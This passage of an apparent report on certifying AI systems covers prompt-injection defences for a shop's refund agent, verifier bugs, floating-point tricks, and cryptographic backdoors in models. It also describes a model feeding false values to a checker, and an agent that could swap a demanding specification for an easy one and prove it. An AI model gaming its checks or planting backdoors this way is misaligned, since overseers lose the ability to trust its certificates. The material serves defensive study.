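Writing the policy is the hardest part for the shop. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) gives a simple example of a policy that treats a tool call as safe if the model generated it from trusted inputs. That rule would stop the coffee-machine trick, but it would also block Ms Lee's legitimate refund, because the item's name came from her email. The shop therefore has to allow some actions on untrusted data, such as refunds for items the warehouse has scanned back in. Each exception is a business decision, and a proof that the software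 enforces the policy cannot show that the decision was sensible.

CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted. That is reasonable when the user is an employee or the owner of a personal assistant, but a chat assistant on a shop's website takes requests from customers who may attack it. The British retailer's customer simply haggled, without hiding any instructions. To apply CaMeL there, the shop would have to treat every customer message as untrusted data and fix the plan in advance. The assistant would then resemble a returns form that a language model fills in. That may be the right design for refunds, but it gives up much of the flexibility that made the shop want an agent.

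### The cost of planning before reading

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, messaging, banking and travel software, with attacks hidden in the data that the agent reads. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without defences, and typically used almost three times as many tokens. A few extra pence per refund would matter little to most shops. The drop in completed tasks may matter more, since it amounts to about one in twelve of the tasks that the undefended agent could do.

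The two percentages measure usefulness. CaMeL's guarantee does not depend on how many of AgentDojo's attacks failed, so a new attack can sharply lower a filter's high score without affecting the guarantee, unless it exploits a bug or a gap in the policy.

Planning before reading does not suit every job. If the employee writes "do whatever the supplier's email asks", the planner cannot write a useful plan without knowing what is in the email. *Twin Agent* (2026) describes the same problem in software engineering, where an agent has to repeatedly read feedback and change its strategy.

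Some designs ease this by letting a little information back to the model in charge, in a form that cannot carry an instruction. In an example from *L3M* (2026), an agent sorts bug reports that anyone can write. A separate model with no access to the project reads each report and decides only whether it describes a fault in a particular component. Ordinary code turns the answer into "yes", "no" or "unclear", and the agent sees only that word. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) does something similar for an agent that arranges meetings by email. The agent has to know when the other person is free, so an isolated model converts the email thread into a list of times, which cannot carry an instruction.

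How much harm an attacker can still do depends on what the agent does with the answer. If a "yes" only moves a bug report up a queue, a false one wastes a few hours of someone's time, but if the agent issues a refund on a "yes", a false one is enough for the attacker to get the money.

Agents that save notes create another way around the labels. Suppose the assistant stores the summary of Ms Lee's email in her customer file, and an employee asks next week for a list of open promises. If the file no longer records that the summary came from an outside email, the assistant will treat her hidden text as trusted data. *SPA* (2026) keeps labels on stored results between requests and hides the contents of those results from the planner. Its multi-request version of AgentDojo revealed such delayed attacks and showed that strong enforcement makes the agent less useful.

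Third-party apps are a further risk, because a malicious app may interfere with the plan. Northeastern University's *Security of LLM Agents* describes ACE, which first writes an abstract plan from trusted information only and then matches its steps to the installed apps. Before execution, a program checks the whole plan against the user's rules about where data may go, so a shop, for example, can learn that a step breaks the rules before it pays a refund. During execution, ACE enforces barriers between the apps.

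### Checking each output

CaMeL controls actions, but many people use a language model for its answers. Some newer designs attach a certificate to each answer or proposed action. The model stays untrusted, and ordinary code must verify that its output has a stated property.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) gives the example of a system that recommends a drug and reports that the evidence supports 95% of its claims. The drug's label, which the system has retrieved, contradicts one of the remaining claims, that the patient's kidneys work well enough for the drug. A score that counts only support hides this contradiction. In Koomullil's design, another model marks which passages support or contradict each claim, and code in the proof language Lean proves that the contradicted claims in the answer stay within a set limit. If they exceed it, the software withholds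 the answer or removes the claims at fault.

The proof covers only the calculation. If the model that marks the passages misreads the label, the certificate will still be valid, but the recommendation may harm the patient. Koomullil lists such dependencies as assumptions in every certificate. In a test on questions about encyclopedia articles, the method caught all the contradictions that Koomullil had inserted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of answers, while a simpler similarity score had to block 26.6% to catch them all. Koomullil had revised the hypotheses over several versions of this test, so the result needs repeating on other material.

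The results for agents were less impressive. Before each action on a set of test files, Lean checked whether the action met certain conditions. The checks blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that Koomullil injected, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden commands and a target of 95%. They did not block any legitimate deletions. The proofs were sound, but a third of the attacks did things that the conditions did not cover. A developer could use the log to find and add the missing conditions, but that only helps against attacks that somebody has already tried.

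### How a model can get around a correct checker

Even a checker with no errors can certify the wrong thing if the model controls what goes into it. *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (Vyas and Stoev, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes a design, such as an electronic filter or a strand of DNA, and a program uses the relevant equations to return "certified", "impossible" or "unknown".

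One of their test requests concerns two objects orbiting each other, with masses fixed at 36 and 29 times the Sun's. The request is to verify that their chirp mass, a quantity used in gravitational-wave astronomy, is 50. The formula is

*M* = (*m*₁*m*₂)^(3/5) / (*m*₁ + *m*₂)^(1/5),

which gives 28.1, so the system ought to refuse. In the weaker version of the system, however, the model enters the masses itself. It can submit two masses of 57.4, for which the chirp mass really is 50, and the program will certify correct physics for the wrong pair of objects.

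The weaker version issued false certificates in 10 of 15 attempts at three such astronomy requests. Across 25 impossible requests from five fields, it issued one false certificate with Llama 3.3 70B and two with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the stronger version, the program takes the fixed masses from the request and calculates the chirp mass itself, so the model cannot enter any of these values. This version issued no false certificates in 80 attempts, including some in which Vyas and Stoev had deliberately put a bug into the program.

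Even if the 80 clean attempts had been a random sample, which they were not, they would show only that the failure rate is below about 4%, at 95% confidence. The system's design is better evidence, since it gives the model no place to enter a false value. The system also remained useful. Gemini produced certified designs for 44 of 50 feasible requests with the program, compared with 26 valid designs without it. But a certificate is only as reliable as the equations behind it, and Vyas and Stoev note that a drug suspension may satisfy the standard theory and still fail in the laboratory because of forces the theory leaves out.

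The same trick can defeat the refund limit. If the model's request includes the price paid, a manipulated model can enter £400 for a £30 kettle, so the code has to look up the price itself. The model should not choose the order number freely either, because it could pick another customer's more expensive order. The shop can take the number from the customer's login instead.

### Guaranteed safe AI

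Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want guarantees of this sort about what AI systems do in the physical world, including systems more intelligent than people. They think testing alone will never be enough. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A self-driving car may also drive safely for a million test miles, then become less safe because other motorists learn to drive more aggressively around it. The paper compares AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

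Their proposal has three components, which a pharmacy's cold store can illustrate. Suppose an AI controls the cooling:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. Here it states that the store warms by at most 0.5°C a minute while the cooling is off.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The store must stay below 8°C.
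- The verifier checks whether a proposed action meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof that others can inspect.

If the store is at 4°C and the AI proposes switching off the cooling for five minutes to save electricity, the verifier approves because the temperature can reach at most 6.5°C. It rejects a ten-minute break because the temperature could reach 9°C, although the real store might have warmed only to 6°C. Like an incomplete verifier for neural networks, it can reject safe actions. The proof is correct, but it applies only to a store with the door shut. If a delivery driver props the door open and the store warms by 1°C a minute, it will reach 9°C during the five-minute break.

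In their proposal, Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that becomes more accurate with more computation. They want public deliberation to set the acceptable level of risk if possible.

### Does the proof only move the problem?

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that Dalrymple and colleagues have not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing tool with about a million users, would rather work out directly what could go wrong. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson adds that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete sets of rules, and that even if they did, it would be very hard to get accurate enough data about the starting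 conditions.

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a world model has to be sound but does not have to be exact. The cold store's model predicts only a limit on the temperature, without needing to know where each carton stands. Ammann also recommends a monitor that compares the world model's predictions with what happens. If the store warmed faster than 0.5°C a minute, the monitor would hand control to a simple backup that turns the cooling on. This makes verification easier, because the verifier only has to show that the backup could still rescue the store after the AI's next few steps.

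The proof covers what follows from its assumptions, and a monitor can detect when one of them fails, as with the open door. So Hatfield-Dodds seems to go too far in objecting, in a comment on this reply, that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. But the objection does show that the word "guaranteed" overstates what the method can provide, and another commenter who works on the approach calls the name a misnomer.

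Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that DNA synthesis machines should require proof that a sequence is safe. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answers that nobody has to prove anything about biology. A safety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine cannot make anything else. This is feasible because it leaves the biology to the board. Hatfield-Dodds is right that the difficulty has moved, but the board can take its time examining one list, which is better than relying on an AI's judgement for every order. The drawback is that researchers cannot make a useful new sequence until the board approves it.

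Ammann suggests a more ambitious rule that would make the machine refuse any virus unless a model of the virus's proteins showed that none of them could help it enter a human cell. The rule would also block some helpful gene therapies, and Ammann accepts that it cannot yet be implemented. Unlike Omohundro's list, it requires a world model of biology, so Dickson's objection fully applies.

Ammann concedes that the approach does not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. He recommends it for fields with well-understood science, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Limiting the approach to such fields avoids this problem but strengthens Hatfield-Dodds's complaint that advocates talk about closed, well-understood systems when asked whether the approach is feasible, but about AI in general when they explain why it is urgent. Ammann wants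 the approach partly because advanced AI may learn to exploit human psychology, and a commenter asks how anyone would build a sound model of that.

Ammann mainly proposes containment for such systems. People would not talk to the AI directly and would receive only solutions with proofs. If the proof also shows that a solution is the only correct one, the AI cannot hide a message in its choice of answer. It can only give the answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. That would be a strong guarantee for a scheduling problem with one best timetable, but few requests to an assistant have a single correct answer.

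### ARIA's change of direction

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the British agency ARIA. Its first director was David Dalrymple, lead author of the 2024 proposal. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in critical industries behind a verified gatekeeper, and so build agreement that powerful AI should run only that way.

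ARIA has since given up much of this plan. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved so quickly that funding a team to train specialised ones had little point. Ammann, who has taken over as director, reports in the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the £18 million set aside for that team went instead to software tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

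The applications have changed too. The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, lists eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA cancelled the second round of projects on physical systems, but first-round projects, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, will run to their planned end. The programme finishes at the end of 2027.

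ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and does not concede the critics' point about world models. However, the change means their main objection will be tested less, because a good world model is easiest to get for software, where programming languages have exact rules. A model of a cold store would have to account for people leaving the door open. Hatfield-Dodds supports verified software but does not regard it as an AI safety agenda. That view may be too narrow, since the gatekeepers are software, and so are the parts of CaMeL that enforce its policy.

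### When proofs become cheap

The effort of writing proofs has long been one of the main obstacles to verified software. In the 2010s, an American defence research programme used seL4, a small operating-system core with a formal proof, to protect real vehicles, including a helicopter. The protection withstood sustained attacks by professional testers. Few organisations copied the method, because the work took experts a long time and, as Ammann notes, the effort grew quickly with the size of the system.

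AI has sharply reduced the work needed to produce machine-checked proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a computer-checked proof that people had expected to take years. An Anthropic model finished it in 11 days, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*, and the result is 13 million lines of Lean. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* reports that Axiom Math used many AI agents to translate the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, into about 16 million lines. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, in about 17 million lines. No person could read that much, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, but a small program can check it.

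These projects began with a short, agreed statement of what to prove, which most software lacks. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line: for any whole number *n* above 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ. Mathematicians had agreed on that statement for centuries, so once they have checked that the Lean version means the same thing, the length of the proof hardly matters. The shop has no such statement for "treat customers fairly and follow our returns policy". And however easy proofs become to produce, they cannot establish a false claim, such as that a chatbot will never write anything harmful.

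The shop could still benefit from automated proof repair. Until recently, someone would have had to repair the proof by hand every time the refund code changed. If an agent can do this overnight, every release can come with a new proof. Because proofs would take less work, the shop could also specify more than a spending limit. It might require the system to pay each approved refund exactly once, even if a server fails halfway through the payment. This requirement is precise, and ordinary tests easily miss violations of it.

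AI can also help with specifications. Ammann suggests using it to find surprising consequences of a draft, and an agent could quickly point out that the refund limit permits a system that never pays anyone. But it would be unwise to let the same agent write the specification, the code and the proof without review. Dalrymple expects proofs to be harder to cheat on than tests because a proof has to cover every case. That is true only while the specification stays fixed. An agent that may edit the specification can replace a demanding requirement with an easy one and then prove it, much as the model in Vyas and Stoev's experiment replaced the masses. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce, so the shop's staff should spend their time reading these.

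## How can anyone check that a certificate is right?

Even a well-chosen specification offers little protection if the verification contains an error, or if the company now runs a different model from the one that was checked. A dishonest developer could also build a model that passes every check and misbehaves later.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

Verifiers are complicated programs with bugs of their own. In the 2026 competition, the organisers recorded wrong or unsupported answers from eight of the 13 verifiers. A verifier lost 150 points for each such answer and earned 10 for each correct one.

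| Verifier | Wrong or unsupported answers | Benchmarks where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, with 661 on safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP (54), three others (4) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | Shifted digits (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generation |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

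These totals include answers that may have been correct but came without valid evidence. Agate, an early-stage tool by David Shriver, received 661 penalties on safeNLP. That benchmark has 662 false properties, so Agate was probably right about nearly all of them. But Shriver reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid, and the organisers could not give credit for a counterexample that failed their check. Without its penalties, NeuralSAT would have finished third. It solved 963 of the 1,080 safeNLP checks, but its 86 penalties there cancelled all the points it earned on them.

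A counterexample is easy to check, because anyone with the network can run it on that input and see the output. Only borderline cases are difficult. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could score. Since 2026, the input has had to meet the specification exactly, and the organisers rerun the network in a fixed software environment. If the output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its answer cannot overturn another tool's proof.

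The competition does not require evidence that a property holds. A claimed proof counts as correct unless somebody finds a counterexample, so ACT's doubtful score of 200 out of 200 on the vision transformers stood. According to *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024), the verifier Marabou also reported proofs for every check on the same benchmark in 2023, but these later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou relied on.

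### Tests with known answers

Zhou and colleagues built a test for such errors by training networks to make mistakes at points chosen in advance. The same training made the networks resist attacks everywhere else, so that verifiers could not find these points with a quick search. They produced 26 small networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, and any verifier that claims a proof for one of these cases is wrong.

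Of the four verifiers tested, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou produced false proofs, and only PyRAT did not. The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a bug in a library that both use to calculate bounds. Some networks contain a layer that averages blocks of neighbouring values. The library treated each block as starting where the previous one ended, so it computed wrong bounds without warning when blocks overlapped or had gaps between them. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had agreed on several of the false proofs, so agreement between verifiers that share code is weak evidence that a proof is correct.

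SAT ReLU, the competition benchmark made from logic puzzles, also has known answers, with 50 true properties and 50 false ones. SAT ReLU and the competition's version of SoundnessBench made up fewer than 5% of the checks in 2026, but they exposed every recorded error by SuperSimple, CORA and α,β-CROWN. The winner's only error came on a test that its own team had proposed. Such tests can find bugs but cannot show that none remain, particularly when tools check large networks, since the networks in the original SoundnessBench take at most 75 input values.

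### Proofs that a small program can check

A verifier can also produce a proof for another program to check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced this for neural networks. For example, in the network with two ReLU units from the section on proofs, whose inputs lie between −1 and 1, the verifier splits the claim that *y* is at most 2.5 into three cases. For each case, it records which known inequalities to add up and how many times to count each.

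| Case | Value of *y* | Inequalities to add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ inactive | At most (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/2 + 1 | ½ × (*x*₁ ≤ 1) and ½ × (−*x*₂ ≤ 1) | *y* ≤ 2 |
| *h*₁ active, *h*₂ inactive | *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 1 × (*x*₁ ≤ 1) and 1 × (*x*₂ ≤ 1) | *y* ≤ 2 |
| Both active | 2*x*₁ | 2 × (*x*₁ ≤ 1) | *y* ≤ 2 |

The checking program confirms that the cases cover every possibility, that the formulas match the network and that the sums are right. Choosing the splits and multipliers is the hard part, but the check does not depend on how the verifier chose them. By the Farkas lemma, suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. If the verifier reached a wrong conclusion because of rounding, the sums for that case will be wrong and the check will fail.

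The main problem is that a proof needs an entry for every case, so its size can grow exponentially with the network. It may be impossible to guarantee a short proof for every true property, and doing so would settle a major open problem in computer science. Verifiers also record many intermediate facts that the proof doesn't need. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that traces which facts the final proof depends on and deletes the rest. On average, this made proofs 37% to 82% smaller, depending on the benchmark, and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but the verifier took 7% to 20% longer.

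The checker can have bugs too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's original checker, written in C++, uses rounded arithmetic, so it is prone to the same rounding errors it is supposed to catch. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) describes a replacement written in Imandra, a language in which programmers can prove that their code is correct. This is feasible because a checker is much simpler than a verifier. Ladner and colleagues hope to require proofs from competitors eventually, but for now almost all published results about neural networks depend on trusting the verifier.

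Proofs about ordinary code, such as the proof of the refund limit, are easier to check because proof languages like Lean already have a small trusted core. But Lean lets a programmer write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. Koomullil therefore requires that the core accept the proof and that Lean's list of the assumptions used contain only its three standard axioms and any others the certificate names. An auditor of the refund code could check both in minutes and spend the remaining time on whether the named assumptions are true.

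### When the computer rounds

Computers usually store numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest, which is called floating-point arithmetic. The common 32-bit format holds 24 binary digits, so it cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1 exactly. A program that works from left to right will calculate

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0,

but one that does the subtraction before adding 1 will get the right answer. A network adds up thousands of numbers in every layer, and the order depends on the chip, the software library and how many inputs the computer processes at once. Most proofs describe a network that never rounds, which no company runs. For instance, the function SoftSign never decreases in exact arithmetic, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that it does in the 32-bit format. A proof that an output can only rise with its input may therefore be false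 for the running program.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already used rounding errors to refute the results of two verifiers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Attila Szász and two colleagues hid sums like the one above in a network that reads handwritten digits, and used the results to switch the network between normal and wrong answers. On one graphics chip, a tampered network labelled 98.11% of test images correctly when it received them ten at a time, but 0.11% when it received them one at a time. The researchers gave several such networks to eight verifiers, and every verifier missed at least two of the hidden switches. Verifying in exact arithmetic would not have helped, because the deployed network does not use it.

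Rounding seems to matter much less when nobody has tampered with the network. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a formally verified certifier that calculates in exact fractions. On three normally trained image classifiers, the tests found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less, and none for test images at the usual radii.

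Murray then altered the digit classifier by adding a million to every value in its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic the two steps cancel almost completely, so the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. In 32-bit arithmetic, the large numbers cause rounding errors big enough to change some answers. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, so an ordinary test would have shown nothing unusual. But a search found that at least 24 of the certificates were false. After a similar change to a classifier of colour photographs, at least 370 certificates, or 7.9% of those issued, were false.

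Murray's own certifier allows for the largest possible rounding error. It rejected every certificate that the search had refuted and still takes only milliseconds per image. The theory behind it has a machine-checked proof, but the program itself is unverified Python code. The allowance is also valid only if the computer rounds in the standard way. A certificate for a deployed network should therefore state the number format, software versions and hardware, along with the inputs it covers.

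### Matching the certificate to the deployed model

The simplest way to tie a certificate to a model is to include a fingerprint of the model's weights. The fingerprint is a short code that a cryptographic hash function computes from the weights, and changing a single weight produces a completely different code. Hashing a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes a little over two minutes at one gigabyte per second. The refund assistant's certificate would also need fingerprints of the assistant's instructions, tools and surrounding code.

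A fingerprint is useful only to somebody who can see the files. If the shop reaches the model over the internet, it has to trust the provider's claim that a reply came from the certified version. Attested hardware offers some evidence, because the processor signs a statement about the software it has loaded, using a key that the manufacturer built in. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) found that running models this way slowed most typical language-model requests by less than 7%. However, the TEE.fail attack of 2025 extracted such keys from servers with less than $1,000 of equipment. The attack required physical access to the machines, which a dishonest provider would already have.

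With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider can prove mathematically that weights with a given fingerprint produced a given output, without revealing the weights or relying on trust in the hardware. It could also prove a test score this way. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, proofs for the shop's 299 test conversations would take about three days, even with only one proof per conversation. Newer systems may be faster, but proving every reply to every customer would still be a much larger job. These proofs also use whole-number arithmetic, so the rounding problem returns if the provider serves customers with a floating-point version of the model.

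*TAO* (2025) proposes a check that takes less computation, in which others accept a result unless somebody challenges it. A challenger reruns the computation, and if the results differ by more than rounding can explain, the protocol narrows the dispute down to a single operation that a referee can check with little computation. The model runs at its normal speed without special hardware. But somebody else must have the weights and be willing to rerun the computation, so this suits open models better than secret ones. The permitted differences also have to be small, since the switches in Szász's networks were hidden in rounding.

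After an update, or a change to one sentence of the assistant's instructions, the fingerprints no longer match and the shop needs new evidence, though the proven refund limit needs no new test. The shop can repeat its test in half a day, or reduce human marking by running the old and new versions on the same fresh sample of requests. If both versions take the same actions in all 299 conversations, the shop can be 95% confident that the rate of forbidden refunds has risen by less than one percentage point.

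### Backdoors that tests cannot find

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that a dishonest supplier can give any classifier a backdoor that testing will not find.

The method uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can create but anyone can verify. Suppose a contractor supplies the classifier that decides whether a customer's photograph shows a damaged product. The contractor adds a routine that checks the lowest digits of the colour values for a valid signature and answers "damaged" if it finds one. With the key, the contractor can sign any photograph by changing its colours imperceptibly. An auditor who can only submit photographs would have to forge a signature to find any photograph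 on which the tampered classifier and a clean one give different answers. The proof assumes that secure signatures exist, as most internet security does.

An auditor with the weights might notice the extra routine. Goldwasser and her colleagues therefore hid a second backdoor in the random numbers used to train a simpler type of model, which is built from random features and has only its final layer adjusted in training. Under a standard assumption in cryptography, nobody can find this backdoor in a reasonable time, even with the weights and the training data. The result does not extend to deep networks in general.

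This is consistent with the worst-case proofs, because a sound verifier cannot certify a photograph if a permitted change would trigger the backdoor. But if no fast program can tell the tampered model from a clean one, a fast verifier that refuses to certify the tampered model will almost always refuse to certify the clean one too. The theorem therefore limits how many good models fast verifiers can certify, but gives no reason to doubt a valid certificate. Szász's networks are different because the proofs covered a computation that the deployed network did not carry out.

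Later work has strengthened both the attack and the defenses against it. *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024) extended the attack to language models, with triggers that an inspector cannot work out even from the weights. The inspector might still notice the unusual circuit, so this guarantee is weaker than undetectability. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), by Goldwasser and others, shows how to remove some backdoors without finding them. The method works only when the correct answers follow a fairly simple mathematical formula, which rules out most uses of photographs or text.

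Randomised smoothing can help against the contractor's trigger. A 512-bit signature changes at most 512 colour values by one step each, which moves the photograph by less than 0.09. If the original photograph has a certified radius of 1.16, the smoothed classifier will give the signed version the same answer, whatever the contractor put in the network. But the shop has to add the noise itself, and a trigger that changes the photograph more could still work.

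An auditor who can only send queries can still get a valid bound from random testing, because ordinary customers will almost never produce the trigger by chance. But the bound doesn't cover the contractor or anyone who has bought the key. For them, the shop would need a safeguard other than testing, such as training its own classifier or capping the total it pays out on photographs alone.

### What an auditor needs

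| Certificate | Materials | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about a network | Weights, specification, number format, software versions, and the written proof if there is one | Run the proof checker, or a second verifier that shares no code with the first |
| Smoothed classifier | Access to the classifier, the noise level, and the number of noisy copies | Repeat the vote with new noise |
| Limits for a single prompt | The model's token probabilities and the program that recognises violations | Add up the probabilities again |
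| Bound from random prompts | Access to the tested version, the sampling code and its seed, transcripts, all labels, and a log of earlier tests | Test new prompts and have people re-mark some of the old replies |
| Proof about surrounding code | Source code, proof, list of assumptions, and logs of the agent's actions | Recheck the proof and look for actions that bypassed the code |

The seed is the number that determines which "random" prompts the sampling code picks. An auditor who has the seed can reproduce the original sample exactly, but a developer who chooses it can cheat by trying many seeds and publishing one that gives a clean result. An assistant that breaks policy in 2% of conversations has only about a 0.24% chance of getting through 299 conversations without a breach. If its developer secretly tries 1,000 seeds, the chance that at least one gives a clean result is about 91%.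 Anyone who reran the test with that seed might see the same clean result. To prevent this, the developer should first publish the fingerprints of the assistant and the sampling code, and then take the seed from a source that nobody involved can control, such as the next national lottery draw.

Logs matter most for guarantees about the surrounding code, because a proof cannot show that every action went through that code. For the refund limit, the auditor can compare the refunds the proven code approved with the payments on the shop's bank statement. A refund that appears only on the bank statement must have bypassed the proven code.

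## What do official AI certificates attest?

IBM holds an official certificate for Granite, its family of openly released language models. The certificate confirms that the way IBM manages Granite meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. Neither the certificate nor the standard specifies an error rate for the models.

ISO/IEC 42001 describes an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and routine checks an organisation uses to handle AI. The organisation has to assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, decide what to measure, keep records, audit itself and correct problems. It also has to go through a list of 38 controls, such as recording where its data came from, and justify any it leaves out. It sets its own targets. A shop could pass whether it tolerates policy breaches in 5% or 0.1% of its refund assistant's conversations,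 provided that it measures the rate and acts on the result.

Gauthier and Leist report in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that the audit firm Schellman finished the work in under three months and found no unmet requirements. This is evidence of orderly development. IBM also stress-tests and digitally signs the models, but says these steps go beyond what certification requires.

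The announcement states that the certificate is for the management system, but it also quotes an IBM vice-president who calls Granite "the first open model family to meet that bar". A customer could easily take this to mean that the auditors tested the models against a performance standard.

An accreditation body, such as ANAB in the United States, checks that certifiers are competent and independent. ISO (2025) added ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for firms that audit AI management systems.

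### BSI's three schemes

On 14 October 2026, the British Standards Institution (BSI), which already certified companies against ISO/IEC 42001, announced three schemes that examine products. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes them in detail.

One scheme covers biometric systems that EU law classes as high-risk, such as those that identify people at a distance or infer their emotions, but not systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity. BSI reviews the technical documentation, the provider's quality management and, where applicable, the model's capabilities and datasets. For now the scheme is a pilot that helps companies prepare. BSI cannot issue the legally required certificate until it becomes a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to make assessments under EU law. The testing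 company DEKRA, which obtained Dutch accreditation for the same kinds of system in March, has not announced that it has become one either.

Of these schemes, BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* comes closest to measuring reliability. BSI tests a finished language-model application together with the customer's own data, prompts, retrieval system and safeguards. It can measure whether answers are correct, relevant and consistent with the facts, how toxic they are, and how good the summaries are. The customer receives an evaluation that lists strengths and areas for improvement. BSI promises "defined, measurable criteria" but advertises no pass mark.

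The shop could learn a lot from such a test of its refund assistant, but without a sampling rule and a confidence level, the result would not be a statistical guarantee. The shop would also learn little about how the assistant responds to customers who try to manipulate it.

The remaining scheme examines how a company manages the risks of one product, using NIST guidance and the standard ISO/IEC 23894. Companies that pass receive a certificate, a technical report and the right to display BSI's Mark of Trust. The shop might earn the mark by showing that it had identified manipulated refunds as a risk, introduced a spending limit and assigned someone to watch for problems. That would be useful evidence about the product, but it wouldn't show how often the product fails.

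### Certificates for agents

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, it requires outside testers to attack the product at least every three months, checking whether the agent invents facts, produces harmful or off-topic replies, or misuses its tools. Schellman (2026), the first firm authorised to audit against the standard, describes testing with thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents. AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while the audit firm examines the company's controls. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that also performs these audits, says auditors review production code, configuration and logs. Its first AIUC-1 audit was of Cresta, a company that provides AI for customer service.

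AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, uses an unauthorised refund as its example. The auditor's evidence would include the settings that restrict the agent's tools, transaction limits, records of its tool calls, and a test in which assessors try to trigger forbidden actions. The auditor would look for something like the refund limit proved in earlier sections, but would only have to see that the limit exists and that the tests did not get past it. This is weaker than a proof that no request can get past the limit.

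The standard's requirements specify how often to test but set no maximum failure rate. The nearest thing to a numerical threshold is an example in the guidance on changes, which suggests formal approval for any change that raises or lowers test scores by 10%.

In August 2026, AIUC certified an agent developed by the consulting firm KPMG. KPMG (2026) reports more than 900 technical tests, and CFO Dive adds that they revealed no critical or major vulnerabilities. These results do not establish a failure rate for ordinary use, because hostile test scenarios are not random draws from ordinary use and the agent may have failed some tests in less serious ways. If 900 randomly selected conversations from ordinary use had all gone well, the failure rate would be below about 0.33%, at 95% confidence.

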